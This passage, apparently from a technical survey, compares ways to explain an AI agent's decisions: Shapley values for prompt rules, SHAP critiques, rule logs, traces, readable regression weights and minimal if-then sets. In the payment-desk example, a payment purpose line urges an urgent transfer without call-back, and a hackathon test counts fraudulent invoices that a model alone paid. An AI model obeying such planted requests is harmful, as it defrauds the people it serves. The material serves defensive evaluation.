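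The theorem is about worst cases, so SHAP can still be useful for some models. For linear models, the scores do show how the output responds. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores could predict which way to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all of these tests. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

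The theorem does not cover removing a rule, because a rule is either present or absent and has no nearby values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete inputs only if the inputs take more than a few distinct values. The six-step membership degrees in XAgents might qualify.

A rule's score also does not show what would happen if a developer edited the rule instead of deleting it. Suppose the rule "Never approve a refund above 500 francs" has a high score. That score comes from runs with the limit at 500 and runs without the rule. It does not measure the effect of a limit of 400, which might work better or might make the agent refuse legitimate requests.

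Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the question directly by running the model on the changed inputs. This can take many model runs if the answer has to hold for every possible small change. In their example with 10 features, detecting whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 model evaluations, even assuming that the model is fairly smooth. A single proposed edit to a rule is much easier to test, because it only requires running the old and new versions on the same tasks enough times to average out the noise.

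### Irrelevant features with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares SHAP with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

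Their first example has three features and the rule $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_3)$, so the output equals $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. One can read this as a routing rule for an agent that uses a medical expert for medical questions and a legal expert for all others. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the question is medical, $x_2$ be 1 if the medical expert is right, and $x_3$ be 1 if the legal expert is right. The output is then 1 if the agent's final answer is right.

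When the medical expert is wrong on a medical question and the legal expert is right, the final answer is wrong, and the legal expert's answer does not affect it. But if all eight combinations of values are equally likely, $x_3$ has a SHAP value of 1/8. When nothing is known, the expected output is 1/2. Learning that the legal expert is right raises it to 3/4, because the question might not be medical. SHAP includes this increase even though the question is medical.

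If instead the question is medical and both experts are right, $x_1$ scores 0 although it is relevant. Learning that the question is medical raises the expected output by 1/4 when only $x_2$ is known, lowers it by 1/4 when only $x_3$ is known, and does not change it in the other coalitions. The two effects cancel, as they do for the two conversion rules.

Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 true-or-false functions of four features, with all 16 inputs for each:

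| Problem | Functions with at least one such input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in absolute value | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.90% |

These percentages make the problems look more frequent than they are, because a function counts if even one of its 16 inputs is bad. Among 1,048,576 inputs, the researchers found 105,184 cases of an irrelevant feature outscoring a relevant one, so at most about 10% of inputs had this problem, which is still a lot for a method people use to rank features. A follow-up, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), proves that an irrelevant feature can have the highest score.

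One can reply that SHAP was never meant to measure this kind of relevance. The score of 1/8 correctly describes how knowing $x_3$ shifts the expected output, and it misleads only a reader who wants to know what fixed this particular output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends the definition of relevance because it follows one that logicians have used since the 1990s. That precedent makes the definition respectable, but a user could want a different one.

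The proposed remedy has changed over time. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that some coalitions should not count. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the problem to the payoff and keeps the Shapley formula. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines the repaired payoff as 1 if a coalition is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the case of the wrong medical expert, only $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and the full set are sufficient, so the scores become 1/2 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$, as one would want.

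Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, their tool for computing these scores, with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured the average overlap between the two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top few features. The overlap was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris dataset. The low overlap on the other datasets confirms that the payoffs measure different things, but it can't show which ranking is more useful.

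Rerunning an agent avoids averaging over imaginary questions, but a version of the problem survives. Suppose rule R sends medical questions to a medical expert, and rule F tells the agent to look the answer up in a handbook if no expert has replied. On a certain question, the expert is wrong and the handbook is right:

| Rules present | Source of the answer | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The model's memory | 0 |
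| F | Handbook | 1 |
| R | Medical expert | 0 |
| R and F | Medical expert | 0 |

The Shapley values are -0.5 for R and +0.5 for F. But in the run the developer wants to explain, the expert replied and the agent never opened the handbook. F's score comes entirely from the coalition without R. Knowing that F would help if R were gone is useful, but F did nothing to produce this answer. Leave-one-out, which gives 0 for F and -1 for R, is the more natural account here.

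The repaired payoff also works in this case. R guarantees the wrong answer with or without F, so R scores 1 and F scores 0. The two conversion rules guarantee the wrong quote only when both are present, so each scores 1/2 instead of 0. An experimenter who has run every subset can compute these scores without further runs, by checking whether each subset's payoff stays the same whichever rules are added to it.

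The repaired scores have two drawbacks. When the agent is noisy, a coalition rarely guarantees a payoff, because a single unusual run can make it insufficient. The scores also can't be negative, because adding a rule to a coalition never removes a guarantee. R's score of 1 means that R determined the payoff, but the developer has to look at the payoff to see that the answer was wrong.

### Rules that the model already follows

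A rule that asks for something the model learned in training, such as "Reply in the customer's language", can score about 0 although every reply obeys it. A rule that the model ignores gets the same score:

| Replies that obey without the rule | Replies that obey with the rule | Score of the rule alone | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99% | 0.01 | The model already behaves this way |
| 2% | 3% | 0.01 | The model ignores the rule |

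The two rates of obedience distinguish these cases, which the score alone can't do. Any experiment whose payoff is obedience to the rule already measures both rates.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) studies this effect for passages of text rather than rules. It distinguishes the contribution of a passage's text, which one can measure by removing the text, from the contribution of the knowledge in it. If the model already has that knowledge, removing the text doesn't remove the knowledge.

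To control what the models knew, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3 further on cybersecurity documents. They gave the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training documents and three from documents they had held back. They scored the passages for each model before and after the extra training, using four attribution methods, including one based on leave-one-out and one based on Shapley values.

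A passage supports an answer equally well whether or not the model has seen it before, so Trinh and colleagues argue that its rank should stay the same. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. If each ranking covers the six passages, two random rankings would agree at about 0.33, so the lowest results are close to chance. Scores from the three methods that rely on the probability of the response generally fell after training, while those from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal activity, changed only slightly.

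The researchers also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages the model had already learned. They used only questions that a model answered correctly without passages after the extra training but not before. The best method labelled 52% of passages correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The way they converted scores into labels may explain part of this failure, but on the two smaller models they also tried every possible threshold, and the results were still close to chance.

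The size of the first effect is harder to judge. The main results include no comparison with a model trained on unrelated documents, so some of the changes in ranking may come from further training in general or from instability in the methods. Training on a few documents may also differ from how a model learns common knowledge during its original training. Whether a lower score is a failure depends on the question. If a developer wants to know what a passage adds to this model, a score near 0 is correct when the model has already learned the passage's content.

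A rule's score describes its effect on one particular model, and more removal runs don't change that. A developer can delete a low-scoring rule to save tokens if the agent behaves well without it on realistic tasks. But suppose the rule tells the agent to reply in the customer's language, and the next model does so only 60% of the time without it. Deleting the rule would then be a mistake, even though its text and purpose are the same. It's worth keeping deleted rules on file and testing them again whenever the model changes.

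### Influence, reasoning and correctness

A high score is evidence that including a rule changed the output in at least some coalitions. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model reasoned with the rule, or that the rule is right.

Suppose a rule states that refunds above 500 francs need a manager's approval. A customer asks for 600 francs, and the agent refers the case to a manager. Without the rule, it approves the refund. If this is the agent's only rule and the payoff is 1 for a referral and 0 for an approval, the rule scores 1. That score doesn't show how the rule led to the referral. The model may have compared 600 with 500, or the mention of a manager may have made it refer refunds of any size, in which case it would have referred a request for 50 francs too.

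Changing the rule's content separates these explanations better than deleting the rule. If the model applies the condition, it should approve the 50 francs, and also the 600 francs once the limit is 800. Passing both tests would show that the output follows the rule's content, but showing how the model arrives at the output would require experiments on its internal activity.

A model can also take a rule into account without any visible effect. If it checks a request for 300 francs against the limit and approves it, deleting the rule does not change the decision, so the rule scores 0 for that request.

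None of these tests shows that the rule is correct. A payoff based on correct answers would expose an outdated rule, as it did for the returns deadline, but it measures the outputs rather than the rule. In a multiple-choice test where the first option happens to be right 60% of the time, a bad rule such as "pick the first option" could score well.

### How people read the scores

Kumar and colleagues review several studies of how people use scores like these. In one, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists who were using interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many participants misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents, yet trusted it enough to use it in deciding whether a model was ready for deployment.

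People also tend to accept scores that match their expectations. Kumar and colleagues cite 2018 fieldwork at a company where project managers called a model useful because its highly ranked features fitted their business intuitions. When some features looked odd, a data scientist explained that models use "a lot of complex math" and may find things that people don't understand. If odd scores can be explained this way, hardly any list of scores could count against a model. The same could happen with scores for an agent's rules.

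Better understanding might not be enough for people to judge whether a model's predictions are correct. In a 2019 experiment also cited in the review, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP explanations helped people do this. All of these studies are from 2020 or earlier and concern predictive models, so they are only indirect evidence about developers who read scores for an agent's rules.

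People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. For example, a customer asks why the agent refused a refund instead of approving it. But Shapley values for rules explain why the payoff differs from that of an agent with no rules, and few customers or developers have that comparison in mind.

Kumar and colleagues add that people prefer causes without which the event would not have happened. They take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. If the beetle has both mutations, people name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing credit among all three. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the ranking agrees with what people would say. But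 a reader can't tell from the two scores of 1/6 that either mutation would have been enough at the right temperature.

It helps to report the comparisons behind a score in words. "Without rule M, the agent answers 70% of these questions correctly instead of 80%; without M and L, it answers 20% correctly" is longer than "M: 0.3, L: 0.3", but a developer can see from it what will happen after deleting one rule or both, without knowing anything about Shapley values.

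## Rule logs, execution traces and minimal rules as explanations

A developer can sometimes explain an agent's decision without calculating Shapley values, by using a log of the rules that fired or a trace of everything the agent did. A rule fires when its condition holds and the program carries out its instruction, but the outcome might have been the same without it. A log or trace may therefore not be enough to show which rules affected the outcome.

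### Firing and mattering

Handschuh and colleagues describe a payment desk that combines code with a language model. The code holds payments above 5,000 francs, and the model reads the stated purpose of each payment and answers "release", "hold" or "block". The system applies the strictest verdict, and the log lists every source that gave it. One payment of 8,400 francs has an urgent request in its purpose line that the clerk transfer the money today without calling back. If the model answers "hold", the log lists both the limit and the model, although the payment would have been held without the limit. If the model answers "block", the limit still fires, but the log lists only the model.

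When the rest of the decision also runs in code, a log can settle both questions. An entry in a hackathon tested this design on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which the agent should have refused to pay. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, the code checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none. (Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the entry's files and did not rerun the test.) If each source gave the same verdicts in the combined system, the 300 invoices divide as follows:

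| Stopped by | Invoices |
|---|---|
| The code checks only | 178 |
| The model only | 89 |
| Both | 33 |

With the number of stopped invoices as the payoff, the Shapley values are 194.5 for the code and 105.5 for the model. Each source gets the invoices that it alone stopped, plus half of the 33 that both stopped. The table is more useful here because it shows how many invoices would get through if either source were missing. The combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. On another set of 600 invoices that the agent should have refused, an earlier version paid 29.

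FrameX, the rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use, saves each model answer with its date, model and prompt, and reuses it whenever the same request recurs. A developer can therefore delete a rule and recompute the decision without calling the model. With ten rules, even all 1,024 subsets could be computed this way. This works as long as the deletion doesn't change what the model receives. Deleting the payment limit leaves the question about the purpose line unchanged, but deleting a rule that chooses the next question in an interview leads to requests with no stored answer. The results also hold only for the stored answers, so they don't show how often the model would have answered differently.

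A rule in a prompt has no event that corresponds to firing, and only a comparison with other prompts can show that the rule mattered.

### Which designs leave an exact record

The payment desk is one of thirteen patterns for coupling models with rules in the October 2026 catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues. In all thirteen, executable rules call the model and treat its answer as data. The patterns differ in what the rules do with the answer, and so in what the record can show:

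| What the rules do | Patterns | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on the basis of the model's answers | Model as Sensor; Model as Translator; Model Proposes, Rules Dispose; Model Selects, Rules Write; Fail-Safe Union | Which rule accepted or refused an answer, or produced the decision | Why the model gave that answer |
| Choose when to call the model and what it sees | Rules Steer the Model; Division by Competence; Rule-Governed Memory | Which rule triggered the call and what text the model received | How the model used the text |
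| Check what the model drafts or suggests | Model as Author; Critique and Repair; Model as Hypothesis Generator; Model as Critic of the Rules | Which checks a draft or suggestion passed | Whether the checks were good enough |
| Label and grade cases for the model to learn from | Rules Teach the Model | The label and grade of each case | Which rules the model applies afterwards |

Rule-Governed Memory describes a system that logs exactly which remembered statements it sent to the model and requires the model to cite the ones it used. A rule can verify that a cited statement was among those sent and is still current, but not that the model used it, because the citation is the model's own report.

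The catalogue leaves out agents in which the model controls the workflow and chooses its own tool calls, which includes most coding agents. It also lists five designs to avoid, including "Prose Policy", a policy that exists only as sentences in a prompt. With this design, a reader can't tell from an answer which sentence the model followed.

Two others produce misleading logs. In a "Silent Rule Override", code outside the rules changes a verdict before the rules receive it. One system recorded "yes" whenever it could not reach the model that was supposed to judge an answer, and its rules then correctly processed a verdict the model had never given. A "Decorative Check" fires on every run, but the system only records its result and never uses it, so the check can't affect the outcome. A developer can find these checks by looking for results that no other rule reads.

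Moving rules into code only to get a log may not be worthwhile. In interviews of up to 48 questions, a model with the rules in its prompt decided at least 58 of 60 cases correctly, while the hybrid decided all 60 correctly. On an easy review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost 0.28 cents per case instead of 0.72. A strict rule can also lower accuracy. A model with 8 billion parameters extracted 60% of values correctly on its own, but only 45% when the system required a verbatim quote for each value, because the rule also rejected correct values.

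### Diagnosing a run from its trace

Where the rules are in the prompt, a developer can still read the trace, which records the agent's actions, tool calls and the results it received. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares diagnosis from traces with SHAP scores. An agent based on o4-mini handled 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking or cancelling a flight. GPT-5 then read each trace, without being told the outcome, and flagged violations in six categories. One category, "state tracking", covers whether the agent kept its information about the booking consistent from step to step.

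The researchers turned each run into a row of six yes-or-no flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and computed SHAP values for its predictions:

| Category | Failed runs with a flag | Successful runs with a flag | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| State tracking | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Tool correctness | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
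| Tool choice | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Error recovery | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Plan adherence | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

The scores are a reasonable summary of many runs. The two highest-ranked categories, intent alignment and state tracking, are the ones whose flags differ most between failed and successful runs. But the scores are absolute values, so they don't show the direction of each effect. Tool correctness ranks third, although runs with this flag succeeded more often than runs without it (70% against 57%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that the flag picks up minor errors that the agent can recover from.

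The sample is also small. The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, although the paper elsewhere reports 28 and 22. Under the 31/19 split, GPT-5 flagged state tracking in 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. By my calculation, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for tests of six categories.

The scores can't show where in a run the failure happened, because in a linear model they depend only on each flag's value, weight and mean. If the 50 runs also served as the baseline, the published average implies that all 16 runs with a state-tracking flag, including the six that succeeded, scored about -0.66 in log-odds for that category, and the other 34 scored about +0.31. Two failed runs with the same values for all six flags get identical scores, even if one agent lost track of the booking at the third step and the other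 at the twentieth. The SHAP study in XAgents had a similar limit, because it worked from a table of membership degrees.

The trace contains the order of events, so a reader can look for the step where the agent's picture of the booking went wrong. However, the study doesn't show that GPT-5 finds the right step, because nobody compared its flags with faults that people had located. GPT-5 flagged error recovery equally often in failed and successful runs. The comparison with SHAP is also uneven, because the SHAP calculation received only the flags, not the steps.

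A second benchmark, with 33 web-browsing tasks, provides even weaker evidence. GPT-5 flagged tool-choice violations in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither of the two successes. Chaduvula and colleagues call such violations "hard blockers", but if the flags were unrelated to success, there would still be a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

A flagged step is therefore a good place to start an experiment. The developer can correct the agent's mistake at that step, rerun the agent from there several times, and see whether it now succeeds.

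### Weights that can be read directly

SHAP is unnecessary when the system that makes the decision is itself a simple sum. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, built such a system for yes-or-no questions about texts, such as which of two headlines will attract more clicks. A language model proposes rules in ordinary language, such as "Headlines that frame content as a surprising outcome provoke curiosity." For each text, the model then applies each rule separately and answers +1 or -1 for the two possible outcomes, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. A logistic regression combines the answers $z_j$:

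$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j \beta_j z_j\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The training procedure shrinks weights towards zero and removes rules that don't help. It then gives the language model the examples with the largest errors, prompts it for better rules, and repeats the process, keeping at most ten rules in the set.

Rule $j$ contributes $\beta_j z_j$ to the log-odds. This is also its exact Shapley value if the payoff is the log-odds and an absent rule counts as one that doesn't apply, because the rule adds the same amount whichever others are present. Computing it takes no additional runs.

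The weights can also show when a rule matters. In one rule set for headlines, the rule about surprise has a weight of 0.039, a rule about relatable situations has 0.005, and a rule about urgency has 0, so the urgency rule never affects the answer. If the constant $b$ is close to zero, the surprise rule decides every case to which it applies. The relatability rule can also fire in those cases, but it affects the answer only when the surprise rule doesn't apply.

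Yang and colleagues also tested what happens when a language model does the combining. They put the finished rules into a prompt, then added the weights, and finally added the logistic regression's own prediction as a reference. These are the average accuracies over their six tasks, in percent:

| Who combines the rules | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 73.5 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
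| Language model with the rules | 70.8 | 69.2 | 67.1 |
| Language model with the rules and weights | 68.6 | 68.8 | 65.5 |
| Language model with the rules, weights and prediction | 71.7 | 69.1 | 68.5 |

Adding the weights lowered average accuracy for all three models. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell on five of the six tasks, by up to 5.2 percentage points. Every model did worse on average than the regression alone, even with the regression's answer in its prompt. On five of the six tasks, the regression's probabilities were also closer to its actual accuracy than DeepSeek-V3.2's were to its own when it had the rules in its prompt.

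Yang and colleagues conclude that language models are good at proposing and applying single rules but poor at weighing them. The second conclusion may be too harsh, because the regression received a separate judgement on each rule, while the prompted model had to apply all the rules and combine them in one answer. A fairer test would have given the prompted model the same separate judgements.

The weights describe the regression. If a developer copies the rules into an agent's prompt, the weights no longer describe how the agent reaches its decision, and adding the weights to the prompt doesn't make the model follow them. The weights also don't explain why the language model labeled a headline as surprising. Learning the rules and weights took about 12 million tokens per task.

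### Minimal sets that fix an answer

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, replace scores with if-then statements about systems that retrieve documents and put them into the prompt. A statement has the form "whenever these documents are present, the answer meets this condition", and it must hold for every combination of the other documents. The user chooses the condition, such as that the answer contradicts clinical evidence. A second form starts with "whenever these documents are absent". The researchers call both forms rules, but these rules describe what the system does and aren't instructions to it.

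In one example, a medical chatbot retrieves five documents, D1 to D5, and wrongly plays down a treatment for Long COVID. The method returns one minimal rule: whenever D2 and D4 are both present, the answer contradicts the evidence. The rule is minimal because it would no longer hold if it named only one of the two documents.

The search starts with all the documents and removes more of them at each stage. If the answer fails the condition for some set, no subset of it can guarantee the condition, so the method skips those subsets. Suppose there are five documents and the chatbot is wrong exactly when it sees both D2 and D4. The method needs one call for the full set, five for the sets of four, three for the sets of three that contain both documents, and one for the pair itself, for a total of 10 calls instead of the 32 needed to test every set.

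In tests on questions that require two of ten documents, the search took about 500 calls to find statements about present documents and about 250 to find statements about absent ones. Finding both kinds in one pass took about 750 calls, while testing every subset would take 1,024. The number of calls still grows exponentially with the number of documents, and Rorseth and colleagues treat ten documents as the practical limit for a direct search.

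A minimal set can show whether removing one document would prevent a wrong answer, even when Shapley values can't. D2 and D4 would each have a Shapley value of 1/2 whether the wrong answer requires both documents or either is enough, as with rules that need each other and redundant rules. If the wrong answer requires both, there is one minimal statement about the pair, and a developer can see that removing either document solves the problem. If either is enough, there is a separate statement for each document, and the developer can see that removing only one won't help.

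The same search works for an agent's rules. For the shop's agent with the outdated returns deadline, it would return "whenever the 14-day rule is in the prompt, the agent refuses the refund", leaving out the rule about apologising. For the two currency rules that cancel out, it would return "whenever both rules are in the prompt, the quote is wrong". The repaired payoff of Létoffé and colleagues uses the same idea of a sufficient set.

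The method's weakness is that "whenever" allows no exceptions. With ten players, a statement about one of them must hold in 512 subsets. If the agent met the condition 99% of the time in each subset, running each subset once would confirm the statement only 0.6% of the time. Rorseth and colleagues repeated each question up to ten times and took a majority vote, and their results with three commercial models barely changed with the number of repetitions. But these were short factual questions with one model call each, and longer agent runs vary more. Requiring the condition to hold in, say, 95% of runs would suit agents better, and the researchers suggest this as future work.

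The model's prior knowledge also affects the statements. In the tests, the method found nearly all the expected statements about present documents, but also many unexpected ones, partly because the models could often answer from memory. When there are no documents, the system returns "N/A" without calling the model. If a model can always answer from memory, it is therefore right as soon as it receives any document, and the method reports each document, even an irrelevant one, as enough to guarantee a correct answer. Running the model with no documents would have shown that none of them was needed.

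### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, so the cheapest one that fits the question is usually the best choice. In this table, $n$ is the number of rules or other players, and noisy agents need several runs wherever it gives one:

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule log | Which executable rules fired in this run? | Rules in code, with all changes to verdicts logged | No extra model calls |
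| Recomputing from stored answers | Would this decision change without this executable rule? | The log, the rules and the stored model answers | No model calls unless the requests change |
| Execution trace | At which step might this run have gone wrong? | A complete trace | A person's time, or a judge model's reading of each trace |
| SHAP over flags, as in Chaduvula and colleagues | Which kinds of violation help predict failure across many runs? | Traces and outcomes of many runs | A judge's reading of every trace, then little computation |
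| Readable weights, as in Yang and colleagues | How much did each rule add to this prediction? | A decision that a weighted sum really makes | Training, then one model call per rule and text |
| Minimal if-then statements | Which players guarantee this outcome, whatever else is present? | The ability to remove players and rerun | Up to $2^n$ runs |
| Leave-one-out | What changes if I remove this rule and keep the rest? | The ability to remove rules and rerun | $n+1$ runs for all rules |
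| Shapley values of rules | What is each rule's average effect across subsets of the others? | The ability to remove rules and rerun | $n+1$ runs per sampled order |

If a customer complains about one refused refund and the refund limit is in code, the log and a recomputed decision are enough to explain the refusal. If the limit is in the prompt, running the agent several times with and without that line is enough to show whether it affects the decision. Shapley values are worth computing when many prompt rules may overlap and someone needs comparable numbers for all of them, for example to decide which parts of a long rules file to test for deletion first.
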